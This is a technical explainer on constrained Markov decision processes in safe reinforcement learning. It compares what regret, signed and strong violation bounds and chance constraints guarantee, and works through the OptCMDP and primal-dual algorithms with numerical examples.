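# What regret and violation bounds for constrained Markov decision processes guarantee

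## What does a violation bound add up?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models sequential decisions in which a learner tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a second total, the cost, under a limit. The cost may represent energy used, time spent near a hazard or damage done. CMDPs are standard in safe reinforcement learning, and since about 2020 researchers have proved a series of theorems about learners that start without knowing how their environment behaves. These theorems bound both regret, which is the total reward the learner forgoes during learning, and constraint violation, which is the total amount by which it exceeds the limit. For some algorithms, the bound on violation is zero.

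The limit applies to expected cost, the average over all possible outcomes of an episode. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves zero violation in this sense, with arbitrarily high probability, for a learner that starts with a known strictly safe policy. A policy whose cost is 1.1 in nine episodes out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth has an expected cost of 1. Under a limit of 1, it can meet this guarantee even though its cost exceeds the limit in nine episodes out of ten.

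### The model and its linear program

Learning proceeds in $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. At every step the learner is in one of $S$ states and chooses one of $A$ actions. It receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$, pays a cost $c_h(s,a)$, both between 0 and 1, and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state and step, the probability of each action. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, and the costs along it sum to the realised cost

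$$C = \sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h, a_h),$$

a random number between 0 and $H$. It stays random when the policy is fixed, because the transitions are random and the policy may be too. Write $J_c(\pi)$ for the mean of $C$ under $\pi$, and $J_r(\pi)$ for the mean total reward. The CMDP problem is then to maximise $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the expected-cost limit.

When the transition probabilities are known, this is an easy problem. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard solution for finite horizons. It replaces the policy by its occupancy measure $x_h(s,a)$, the probability that the learner is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these probabilities, which leaves a linear program:

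$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{h,s,a} x_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} x_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le \tau,$$

$$\sum_a x_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, x_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for } h \ge 2.$$

The second line requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there. A similar condition makes the state probabilities at the first step match the starting distribution. The program has $SAH$ unknowns, and dividing $x_h(s,a)$ by its sum over actions recovers the policy.

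The solution may have to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. Suppose the first action of a ten-step episode commits the learner to a fast route or a slow one. The fast route earns 1 and costs 1 at every step, the slow route earns and costs nothing, and the cost limit is $\tau = 1$. Always taking the fast route costs 10, which breaks the limit, and always taking the slow route earns nothing. The linear program's solution is to take the fast route with probability 0.1, for an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 1. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Eitan Altman with establishing in 1999 that optimal policies may be stochastic, and they connect this with having several constraints, although the example here has only one.

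Not much randomising is needed, though. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for long-run average rewards, that a policy never has to randomise in more states than there are constraints. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that, for discounted rewards with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomisation. The finite-horizon program is similar, since a corner solution of a linear program has no more non-zero unknowns than binding constraints. With a single constraint, it is enough to randomise between two actions in one state.

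Under a limit on expected cost, Bellman's principle of optimality can also fail. This is the rule that an optimal policy is optimal from every later state onwards, and ordinary planning relies on it to work backwards from the last step. With an expected-cost limit, the right action in one state can depend on how much cost the policy incurs in other states, including states that the present trajectory will never visit. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) attributes this failure to the expectation, since the only optimal policy may violate the principle when the limits are on expected frequencies, but not when they are on the sample path.

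### Three policies with the same mean

The learner on the two routes keeps its average cost over its own coin flip within the limit, but its cost in any one episode is either 10 or 0. To compare this with other ways of reaching the same average cost, let $H = 10$, and let $b$ be the trajectory threshold, which the realised cost of a single trajectory should not exceed. In general $b$ may differ from $\tau$, but here both equal 1.

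- Policy 1 always costs exactly 1.
- Policy 2 costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, like the learner on the two routes.
- Policy 3 costs 1.1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0.1, like the policy at the beginning.

All three policies have mean cost 1, but they differ in exceedance probability, the probability under a fixed policy that $C$ is greater than $b$. It is 0 for Policy 1, 0.1 for Policy 2 and 0.9 for Policy 3. The exceedance probability can be high even when the mean is strictly below the limit. If Policy 3's low-cost episodes cost 0 instead of 0.1, its mean falls to 0.99, but its exceedance probability is still 0.9.

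Tetteh and Fleming (2026, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*) give an example like Policy 2 on the scale of a robotics benchmark. A policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well under a budget of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. They point out that a training method that adjusts its penalty by the mean excess treats any two policies with equal means alike.

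The linear program's cost constraint is a sum of the average costs at each step, so it doesn't capture how costs at different steps occur together. Suppose each of ten steps costs 1 with probability 0.1. The costly steps may all fall in the same trajectory, so that one trajectory in ten has a total cost of 10, as in Policy 2. Or every trajectory may have exactly one costly step, equally likely to be any of the ten, which is one way to produce Policy 1. The average cost at each step is 0.1 in both cases. Distinguishing them requires the joint distribution of costs across steps, and a constraint that depends on this distribution is no longer linear. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give this as the reason why limits on exceedance are harder to handle, since the set of permitted policies is in general no longer convex.

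### Adding up over episodes

A learner in an unknown environment plays a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, one per episode, and revises them as data come in. Reward regret compares their expected reward with that of $\pi^*$, the best policy that respects the limit:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl( J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k) \bigr).$$

For cost there are two sums in common use. Signed violation adds up the differences from the limit as they come, and strong violation adds up only the excesses:

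$$\text{Signed}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl( J_c(\pi_k) - \tau \bigr), \qquad \text{Strong}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - \tau\}.$$

With several constraints, Efroni and colleagues take the largest of the sums. A bound is useful when it is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than $K$, as $\sqrt{K}$ does. The bound on the average violation per episode then shrinks towards zero.

In the signed sum, a safe episode can offset an unsafe one. If the learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 2 and 0, under a limit of 1, its signed violation returns to zero after every second episode, while its strong violation after $K$ episodes is $K/2$. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, note that such a learner can also have zero regret, because its unsafe policies earn more than $\pi^*$ and its very safe ones earn less. They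 attribute the cancellation to oscillations that actually occur in primal-dual algorithms, which learn a weight for the cost alongside the policy. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), by an overlapping group, had already said that they do not consider this behaviour safe in practical applications. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the strong sums "much more reasonable" for the same reason.

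Notation can hide which sum a theorem bounds. Liu and colleagues, in the part of their paper on bounded violation, take the positive part of the whole sum, after the cancelling has happened. Efroni and colleagues put it inside the sum, around each episode's term. Both versions carry the same little plus sign. (Müller and colleagues also write the constraint the other way up, as a floor under a utility instead of a ceiling on a cost, which changes nothing in the arithmetic.)

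A bound on strong violation, unlike one on signed violation, caps the number of episodes in which expected cost is over the limit by a given amount. Each episode that is over by at least $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the sum, so the number of such episodes is at most the sum divided by $\varepsilon$. If strong violation comes to 1,000 after a million episodes, then at most 10,000 of them, or one per cent, used a policy whose expected cost was over the limit by 0.1 or more. Müller and colleagues describe this as approximate safety in most episodes.

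But "safety" in that phrase still refers to the mean. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, motivate the strong sum with automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches of a threshold may do irreversible harm, and with power grids, where repeated violations build up stress. They argue that such harms cannot be averaged out. Strong violation prevents averaging across episodes, but $J_c(\pi_k)$ is already a mean over all the trajectories the policy might have produced in an episode before anyone takes its positive part. A severe breach in one patient happens in one trajectory, so that episode adds nothing to the sum if the policy's other possible trajectories have low enough costs.

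One could take the positive part inside the expectation and add up the mean of $\max\{0, C - \tau\}$. Policy 1 would then contribute 0 per episode, Policy 2 0.9 and Policy 3 0.09, whereas all three contribute 0 under strong violation.

The table shows each quantity when a learner plays one of the three policies in every episode. The rows are ordered from the weakest claim about an individual trajectory to the strongest.

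| Quantity | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward regret | depends only on reward | depends only on reward | depends only on reward |
| Signed violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exceedance probability, $b = 1$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Largest realised cost | 1 | 10 | 1.1 |

This ranking is only partly based on which bounds imply others. Regret comes first because a regret bound does not limit cost; a learner that ignores the cost limit can even have negative regret. A bound on strong violation implies the same bound on signed violation, as Efroni and colleagues remark, but the alternating learner shows that the converse fails.

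Strong violation and exceedance probability are not ordered, because a policy can be low on one and high on the other. Policy 3 has no strong violation but exceeds the threshold with probability 0.9. Conversely, a policy whose cost is 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise has an exceedance probability of 0.1, but its mean cost is 1.9, so it adds 0.9 to strong violation in every episode. Exceedance probability is higher in the table because it describes trajectories, which most people have in mind when they ask whether a system is safe. Markov's inequality gives a bound on exceedance probability from the mean, but when $b = \tau$ that bound is 1, which is uninformative.

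If the realised cost satisfies $C \le b$ in every trajectory, the exceedance probability is zero. There is also no strong violation if $b \le \tau$. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) observe that constraints which must hold with probability 1 usually reduce reward, as expected, because they exclude more policies. They also show that the relation between means and probabilities is stronger in the special case where cost counts visits to unsafe states.

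Policies 2 and 3 rank in opposite orders in the last two rows. Policy 3 exceeds the threshold far more often, but Policy 2 exceeds it by a much larger amount. Which policy is worse depends on what the threshold represents. If it is the load at which a cable snaps, frequency matters and Policy 3 is much worse. If harm is proportional to the excess, Policy 2 does ten times as much harm.

### Two different probabilities

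Nearly every theorem in this literature holds "with probability at least $1 - \delta$", and it is tempting to read that as a statement about how often things go wrong in operation. Liu and colleagues define zero violation by the requirement

$$\Pr\bigl( J_c(\pi_k) \le \tau \ \text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, K \bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The confidence parameter $\delta$ applies to the whole learning run. The policies $\pi_k$ are random because the learner computes them from data, which may be misleading. In the proofs, the learner keeps confidence intervals around its estimates of costs and transitions, and $\delta$ bounds the probability that at least one interval misses the true value during the run. If none does, the inequality inside the brackets holds in all $K$ episodes. The inequality doesn't include the randomness within episode $k$ because $J_c(\pi_k)$ already averages over it.

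A chance constraint uses probability differently. It is the requirement that, for a fixed policy,

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi ( C > b ) \le q,$$

where $q$ is the allowed level. No data and no estimates come into it. Someone who knew the environment perfectly, and could set $\delta$ to zero, would still have to choose $q$, and a policy with an exceedance probability of 0.05 would still go over the threshold in about 50 episodes out of every 1,000.

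Lowering $\delta$ and lowering $q$ also have different consequences. In the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, the width of the confidence intervals grows with the square root of $\log(16 S^2 A H K / \delta)$. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, cutting $\delta$ by a factor of 50,000, from 0.05 to one in a million, widens the intervals by only about 18 per cent. The exceedance probability of Policy 3 stays at 0.9. Lowering $q$ changes which policies are admissible. At $q = 0.05$, Policies 2 and 3 are both inadmissible, however much reward they earn.

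Lu and Yi's main theorem, for discounted costs over an infinite horizon, contains both probabilities, one nested in the other. Under this theorem, the algorithm returns, with high probability over the samples, a policy whose exceedance probability is within the allowed level. Lu and Yi write $\zeta$ for the confidence parameter and $\delta_i$ for the allowed level of the $i$-th constraint, so their $\delta$ is the $q$ used here. Kushwaha and colleagues also write $\delta$ for a permitted probability of failure.

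Together, $\delta$ and $q$ bound the probability that the next trajectory exceeds the threshold $b$. The learning run misleads the learner with probability at most $\delta$, and if it does not, the trajectory exceeds $b$ with probability at most $q$. The total probability is therefore at most $\delta + q$, which is 6 per cent for $\delta = 0.01$ and $q = 0.05$. A theorem about expected cost gives a value for $\delta$ but not for $q$.

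## How do optimistic algorithms bound violation?

OptCMDP, the first algorithm in the paper by Efroni and colleagues, has a bound on strong violation that grows as $\sqrt{K}$. It assumes that some policy respects the limit, but it doesn't need a safe policy to start from. The learner plans optimistically, shifting its estimates by their uncertainty so that rewards look higher and costs look lower. Raising the reward estimates is a standard way to encourage exploration, because a rarely tried action looks good until the learner has enough data to correct the estimate. Lowering the cost estimates also makes the cost of a rarely tried action look low, so the learner may exceed the limit while it gathers that data.

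### One episode of OptCMDP

At the start of each episode, the learner counts the number of times $n$ it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. It then computes the average reward $\hat r$ and average cost $\hat c$ over those visits, and the fraction $\hat P$ of them that led to each next state. These estimates form its empirical model.

It then puts an interval around every estimate. With a single cost limit, the half-widths are

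$$\beta^c = \sqrt{\frac{L_c}{n}}, \qquad \beta^P(s') = 2\sqrt{\frac{\hat P(s')\,(1-\hat P(s'))\,L_P}{n}} + \frac{14\,L_P}{3n},$$

where $L_c = 2\ln(12SAHK/\delta)$, $L_P = \ln(6SAHK/\delta)$, and an action that the learner has never tried counts as $n=1$. Rewards have the same width as costs. Take 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$. After 100 visits the cost of an action is uncertain by 0.72 either way, which is nearly useless for a number between 0 and 1. After 10,000 visits the uncertainty is 0.07. The width for transitions depends on the probability itself: after 10,000 visits it is about 0.06 for a next state with an estimated probability of 0.5, and about 0.03 for one with 0.05.

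For costs, the learner uses only the lower confidence bound, $\tilde c = \hat c - \beta^c$. This rules out no permitted policy, since lowering a cost cannot push a policy over the limit. For rewards, it uses the upper confidence bound, $\tilde r = \hat r + \beta^c$.

Transitions are harder, because no single value is the most favourable. Probability that moves towards one next state has to come from another, and which move helps depends on what the policy does afterwards. The learner therefore has to choose the policy and the transition probabilities together. In the linear program for a known model, the occupancy measure $x_h(s,a)$ is unknown and the transition probabilities are given. If both are unknown, the program contains their product and is no longer linear. Efroni and colleagues make the product itself the unknown, $z_h(s,a,s') = P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,x_h(s,a)$, which is the probability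 of being in $s$, taking $a$ and arriving in $s'$. The extended linear program is

$$\max_{z \ge 0} \sum_{h,s,a,s'} z_h(s,a,s')\,\tilde r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a,s'} z_h(s,a,s')\,\tilde c_h(s,a) \le \tau,$$

$$\bigl(\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) - \beta^P\bigr) \sum_y z_h(s,a,y) \;\le\; z_h(s,a,s') \;\le\; \bigl(\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) + \beta^P\bigr) \sum_y z_h(s,a,y),$$

together with the same conditions as before on the flow of probability from step to step. The second line keeps the implied transition probabilities inside their intervals. Dividing out the sums recovers a policy $\pi_k$ and an optimistic transition model $\tilde P_k$.

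In each episode, the learner plays $\pi_k$, adds the new trajectory to its counts and solves the program again. The program has on the order of $S^2AH$ unknowns, which is 16,000 in the example.

### Unsafe by design

For example, suppose the earlier learner with a fast and a slow route, under a limit of 1, knows everything about the routes except the cost of the fast one. It uses OptCMDP's interval for that cost, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a planned run of a million episodes. With three states and two actions, $L_c$ is about 47. After $n$ trips on the fast route, the learner has seen a cost of 1 every time, but it plans with a cost of $1 - \sqrt{47/n}$ per step.

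For about the first 60 episodes, the whole fast route appears to cost less than 1, so the learner takes it every time, at a true cost of 10. After that it randomises, taking the fast route with the probability that makes the optimistic expected cost equal to 1. The true expected cost is then $1/(1-\sqrt{47/n})$, which is about 1.22 after 10,000 episodes and 1.02 after a million. The expected cost exceeds the limit of 1 in all million episodes, even though the slow route was known from the start to cost nothing.

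Its total excess still grows slowly, from about 4,700 after 10,000 episodes to 44,000 after a million. A hundred times as many episodes lead to about nine times as much violation. This $\sqrt{K}$ rate comes from the confidence width, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE* that a policy can meet the limit in the optimistic model and break it in the true one. They also ran OptCMDP, which they say nobody had implemented before. One of their two main test problems was media streaming from a wireless base station, where the learner tries to keep a buffer from running empty but may use the fast service in only five of the ten steps on average. OptCMDP reached the square-root pattern in regret sooner than the algorithms designed to avoid violation, but it significantly exceeded the limit while learning.

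In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) conclude that such algorithms do not suit applications where a single violation can cause substantial problems. Pessimistic planning adds the width to the cost instead of subtracting it, which would have kept every episode in the two-route example within the limit.

### The proof

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains its true value in every episode, and no action has far fewer visits than expected under the policies played so far. The rest of the proof assumes this good event.

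On the good event, the true transition probabilities are among those allowed in the extended program, and the optimistic costs are no higher than the true ones. Any policy that meets the cost limit under the true model therefore also meets it in the program. This includes the best such policy, $\pi^*$, so in every episode the program has a solution, and its optimistic reward is at least the true reward of $\pi^*$.

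This step requires only that some policy respects the limit, not that one stays below it by a positive margin, called a Slater gap. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) also subtract a bonus from the estimated costs in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*. They too obtain regret and strong violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ without a Slater gap, even when an adversary picks the rewards, as long as the costs come from a fixed distribution.

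Now let $\tilde J_k(\pi_k)$ be the expected cost of the chosen policy in the optimistic model. The true excess splits into two parts:

$$J_c(\pi_k) - \tau = \bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - \tilde J_k(\pi_k)\bigr) + \bigl(\tilde J_k(\pi_k) - \tau\bigr).$$

The program enforces $\tilde J_k(\pi_k) \le \tau$, so the true cost exceeds $\tau$ by at most the gap between the true and optimistic costs. This gap can have either sign, because the program picks transitions to raise reward, not to lower cost, so the proof bounds its absolute value. The argument applies to each episode separately, so the bound holds for strong violation.

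To measure the gap, Efroni and colleagues use an identity known as the value difference lemma:

$$J_c(\pi_k) - \tilde J_k(\pi_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Bigl( (c_h - \tilde c_h)(s_h,a_h) + \sum_{s'} (P_h - \tilde P_h)(s' \mid s_h,a_h)\, \tilde V_{h+1}(s') \Bigr)\right].$$

Here $\tilde V_{h+1}(s')$ is the optimistic cost of the rest of the episode from state $s'$, which is at most about $H$. The expectation is over trajectories of $\pi_k$ in the real environment. An error in the model therefore matters only to the extent that the policy visits the states and actions where it occurs, and those visits produce data that reduce the error.

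At each visited state and action, the error in the cost is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the error in the transitions is of order $H\sqrt{\mathcal N/n}$, where $\mathcal N$ is the number of possible next states. The transition error grows with $\sqrt{\mathcal N}$ because the intervals are narrower for improbable next states. If all the intervals were equally wide, it would grow with $\mathcal N$.

What remains is counting. Suppose the learner takes one particular action, in one state at one step, $m$ times over the whole run. The widths it meets there add up to at most

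$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt 3} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \le 2\sqrt m.$$

The $KH$ visits are divided among $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step. The sum of the square roots of the visit counts is largest when the visits are spread evenly, when it equals $\sqrt{SAH \cdot KH} = H\sqrt{SAK}$. Multiplying by the transition error's factor $H\sqrt{\mathcal N}$ gives a total of order $H^2\sqrt{S \mathcal N A K}$. The same argument bounds the regret, again counting only the positive terms.

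### What the theorem says, and what $\mathcal N$ counts

As printed, the theorem for OptCMDP states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, both strong violation and the positive part of regret are at most

$$\tilde O\Bigl(\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4 K} + (\sqrt{\mathcal N} + H)H^2SA\Bigr)$$

at every point of the run, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The number of actions is missing from the leading term. This looks like a slip, because the paper's own counting lemma includes a factor $\sqrt A$, and the leading term should be $\sqrt{S\mathcal N A H^4K}$.

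The meaning of $\mathcal N$ has also caused confusion. Efroni and colleagues define it as the "maximum number of non-zero transition probabilities across the entire state-action pairs". This could mean the total over all pairs, which may be as large as $S^2A$, or the largest number for any one pair, which is at most $S$. The proofs use the second meaning, since they rely on the next-state distribution for one state and action having at most $\mathcal N$ non-zero entries, so $\mathcal N \le S$. Liu and colleagues, in the 2021 paper on zero violation, use the bound $S^2A$ and therefore list OptCMDP at $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$. Bura and colleagues list it at $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$, as do Yu and colleagues, which agrees with the proof when every state can follow every other.

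The difference affects how long a run must be before the theorem gives a nontrivial bound. With $S=20$, $A=4$, $H=10$ and $\tau=1$, a policy's cost is at most 10, so strong violation is at most $9K$ whatever the learner does. The table shows when each form of the leading term, without constants and logarithms, drops below this trivial bound.

| Form of the leading term | Assumption about $\mathcal N$ | Episodes before it beats $9K$ |
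|---|---|---|
| $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | at most $S^2A$ | about 4 million |
| $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | at most $S$ | about 198,000 |
| $H^2\sqrt{3SAK}$ | 3 possible next states | about 30,000 |

The true figures are much larger because, by a rough count, the constants and the logarithm in OptCMDP's transition intervals multiply the leading term by about 40. The required number of episodes grows with the square of that factor, so 198,000 becomes several hundred million. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but even for a problem of this modest size, the theorem gives a designer no useful guarantee until that many episodes have passed.

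### A smaller program with a larger constant

OptCMDP-bonus, the second algorithm in the paper, avoids the extended program. It plans with the empirical transition probabilities $\hat P$ as if they were correct, and makes up for their error by lowering the costs further. From each estimated cost it subtracts a bonus

$$b = \beta^c + H \sum_{s'} \beta^P(s'),$$

and it adds the same bonus to each reward. The second term is large enough because an error in the transition probabilities can change the expected cost of the rest of the episode by at most $H$ times the total error. With the transitions fixed, the ordinary linear program is enough, and the number of unknowns falls by a factor of $S$, from 16,000 to 800 in the example. The proof has the same outline.

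The leading term in the bound is also the same, but the term that does not grow with $K$ rises to $S^2H^4A(\mathcal N H + S)$ because the bonus can push costs far below zero. In OptCMDP the optimistic cost of the rest of an episode is roughly between 0 and $H$, but here it can fall to about $-\sqrt S H^2$, and errors in the transitions multiply these larger numbers. In a problem without constraints, the learner would cut off negative values at zero as it planned backwards from the last step. With a cost limit, Bellman's principle fails, so the learner can't plan this way. Efroni and colleagues did not see how to put the cut-off into a linear program and left open whether an efficient method exists.

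With $S = \mathcal N = 20$, $A=4$ and $H=10$, the constant term is about 116,000 for OptCMDP and 3.5 billion for OptCMDP-bonus. Even without hidden constants, then, the bound for OptCMDP-bonus beats $9K$ only after about 400 million episodes. The paper's summary table leaves these terms out, although its caption warns that the one for OptCMDP-bonus is significantly worse. A reader who compares the two algorithms by their $\sqrt K$ terms would think that the cheaper computation is free. (The paper's dual methods are cheaper still to run, but their bounds are only on signed sums.)

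### From a $\sqrt K$ bound to a number of bad episodes

Suppose an algorithm has a strong violation bound of $100\sqrt K$. The factor 100 is illustrative, though the two-route learner's total was about $44\sqrt K$. Over a million episodes, the bound allows a total excess of 100,000, or an average of 0.1 per episode. Dividing the total by the size of the excess, as before, shows that up to 200,000 episodes, one in five, may use a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit by 0.5 or more. For an excess of 0.1, the same division gives a million, so every episode could exceed the limit by that much without violating the bound.

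As $K$ grows, the bound permits a smaller share of bad episodes but a larger number of them. The run has to last 400 million episodes before the permitted share that are over by 0.5 falls below one per cent, and 4 million episodes may then be bad. Violation can therefore be sublinear while the number of unsafe episodes keeps growing, and that number matters more than the share if each unsafe episode harms somebody.

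The bound also doesn't restrict when the bad episodes happen. A learner could respect the limit for 800,000 episodes, exceed it by 0.5 in each of the next 200,000, and still satisfy the bound at a million. OptCMDP is unlikely to behave like this, because its confidence widths shrink in the parts of the environment it visits. The two-route learner exceeds the limit by 0.5 or more in only about 1,900 episodes, all near the start, although its total excess is large enough for 88,000 such episodes. But in a larger problem, a part of the environment that the learner seldom reaches can remain poorly known for a long time, and the learner will underestimate the cost there until it has visited often enough.

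*A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) also uses optimistic planning with a linear program, but bounds the number of episodes directly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner needs on the order of $SA\,\mathcal N^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and within $\varepsilon$ of the limit. For the example with three possible next states and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this comes to 288,000 episodes. Unlike the count derived from a $\sqrt K$ bound, this number has no factor that grows as $\sqrt K$, but it does not limit how large the excess is in each of those episodes.

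### How far from the best possible rate?

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) still cites *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) for $\sqrt K$ regret and strong violation by linear programming. The dependence on $K$ can't improve in general, because even without constraints no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. Yu and colleagues point out that this lower bound also applies to CMDPs, since a problem whose costs are all zero is a CMDP. OptCMDP's bound is larger by a factor of up to $\sqrt{SH}$, or about 14 in the example.

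Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, explain why the sharper proofs for unconstrained problems don't transfer to constrained ones. The proof above is loose because it replaces the cost of the rest of the episode with its maximum, $H$. It does so because the learner computes that cost from the same data as the transition estimates, so their errors may be correlated. One sharper proof uses Bellman's principle, which fails under a cost limit. Another relies on planning backwards, so that the values for later steps don't depend on the transition estimates for earlier ones, but a policy that has to meet a limit on the whole episode depends on the estimates for every step.

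Liu, Li and Yang's own algorithm makes backward planning possible again by replacing the limit with a penalty on cost. It returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and within $\varepsilon$ of the limit after about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the lower bound for problems without constraints. In the example, that is 320,000 episodes for $\varepsilon=0.5$, regardless of how many next states are possible. However, they measure violation during learning by the signed sum, so their faster rate does not replace OptCMDP's bound on strong violation.

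## How do primal-dual algorithms bound violation?

OptCMDP solves a large linear program with a cost limit in every episode. Primal-dual algorithms replace the limit with a penalty on cost, whose weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Each episode then takes much less computation, and Müller and colleagues note that most modern safe reinforcement learning with neural networks uses the same approach. However, the bounds for the basic versions are on signed violation, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

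### A price on cost

The Lagrangian of the CMDP problem combines expected reward and expected cost in one number:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda \bigl( J_c(\pi) - \tau \bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that $L$ subtracts per unit of expected cost. In the corresponding game, the learner chooses $\pi$ to maximize $L$, and an opponent then chooses $\lambda$ to minimize it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which makes $L$ equal to the expected reward. The learner's best choice is therefore $\pi^*$, the solution of the CMDP.

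The value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to choose the multiplier $\lambda$ before the learner chooses a policy. This property, called strong duality, holds because the CMDP is a linear program in the occupancy measure. The learner can therefore search for the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ instead of enforcing the constraint directly. When $\lambda$ is fixed, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r - \lambda c$, so Bellman's principle applies again and the learner can plan backwards from the last step.

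In the earlier example with two routes and a limit of 1, the fast route has reward 10 and cost 10, so it is worth $10 - 10\lambda$ when the multiplier is $\lambda$. The slow route is worth 0. The fast route is better when $\lambda < 1$ and the slow route is better when $\lambda > 1$, so $\lambda^* = 1$. At $\lambda^*$, every way of dividing episodes between the routes is equally good, including always taking the fast one. Knowing $\lambda^*$ is therefore not enough to find the optimal policy, which takes the fast route with probability 0.1.

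### One episode of each algorithm

OptDual-CMDP, the third algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, starts with a price of zero and uses the same confidence intervals as OptCMDP. In episode $k$ it plans backwards with high estimates of reward and low estimates of cost. For each state and action, it picks the transition probabilities within their intervals that make the rest of the episode look best at the current price $\lambda_k$. It then picks the best action. The result is a policy $\pi_k$ with an optimistic expected cost $\tilde J_k$, and the learner adjusts the price by

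$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\tilde J_k - \tau)\bigr\}.$$

The algorithm plays $\pi_k$ for one episode and adds the trajectory to its counts. The step size is $\eta = \rho/(H\sqrt K)$, where $\rho$ is an upper bound on $\lambda^*$.

The learner updates the dual variable using $\tilde J_k$, a mean it computes from its model, not the realised cost $C$. A trajectory with a cost of 10 therefore changes the dual variable only through its effect on the estimates.

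OptPrimalDual-CMDP doesn't plan at all. It uses the empirical transition probabilities with a bonus, like OptCMDP-bonus, and works out what its current policy would earn and cost from each state after each action. Call these values $Q_r$ and $Q_c$. It then shifts probability towards actions that score well at the current price:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\bigl(\alpha\,( Q_r(s,a) - \lambda_k Q_c(s,a) )\bigr).$$

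The learner updates the Lagrange multiplier as before but also caps it at $\rho$, because otherwise the scores could grow without limit. With four actions and a million episodes, the paper's choice of $\alpha$ changes the odds between two actions by at most 0.17 per cent per episode.

Evaluating a fixed policy takes one backward pass, during which the learner can set negative values to zero. OptPrimalDual-CMDP therefore avoids the very large constant term of OptCMDP-bonus.

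### Why the signed total stays small

In OptDual-CMDP, taking the maximum with zero can only raise the price, so $\lambda_{k+1} \ge \lambda_k + \eta(\tilde J_k - \tau)$. When we add this up over all episodes, the intermediate prices cancel and leave

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(\tilde J_k - \tau\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta} = \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

The summed excess is at most the final dual variable divided by the step size $\eta$. If the dual variable stays below a constant and $\eta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, the sum grows no faster than $\sqrt K$.

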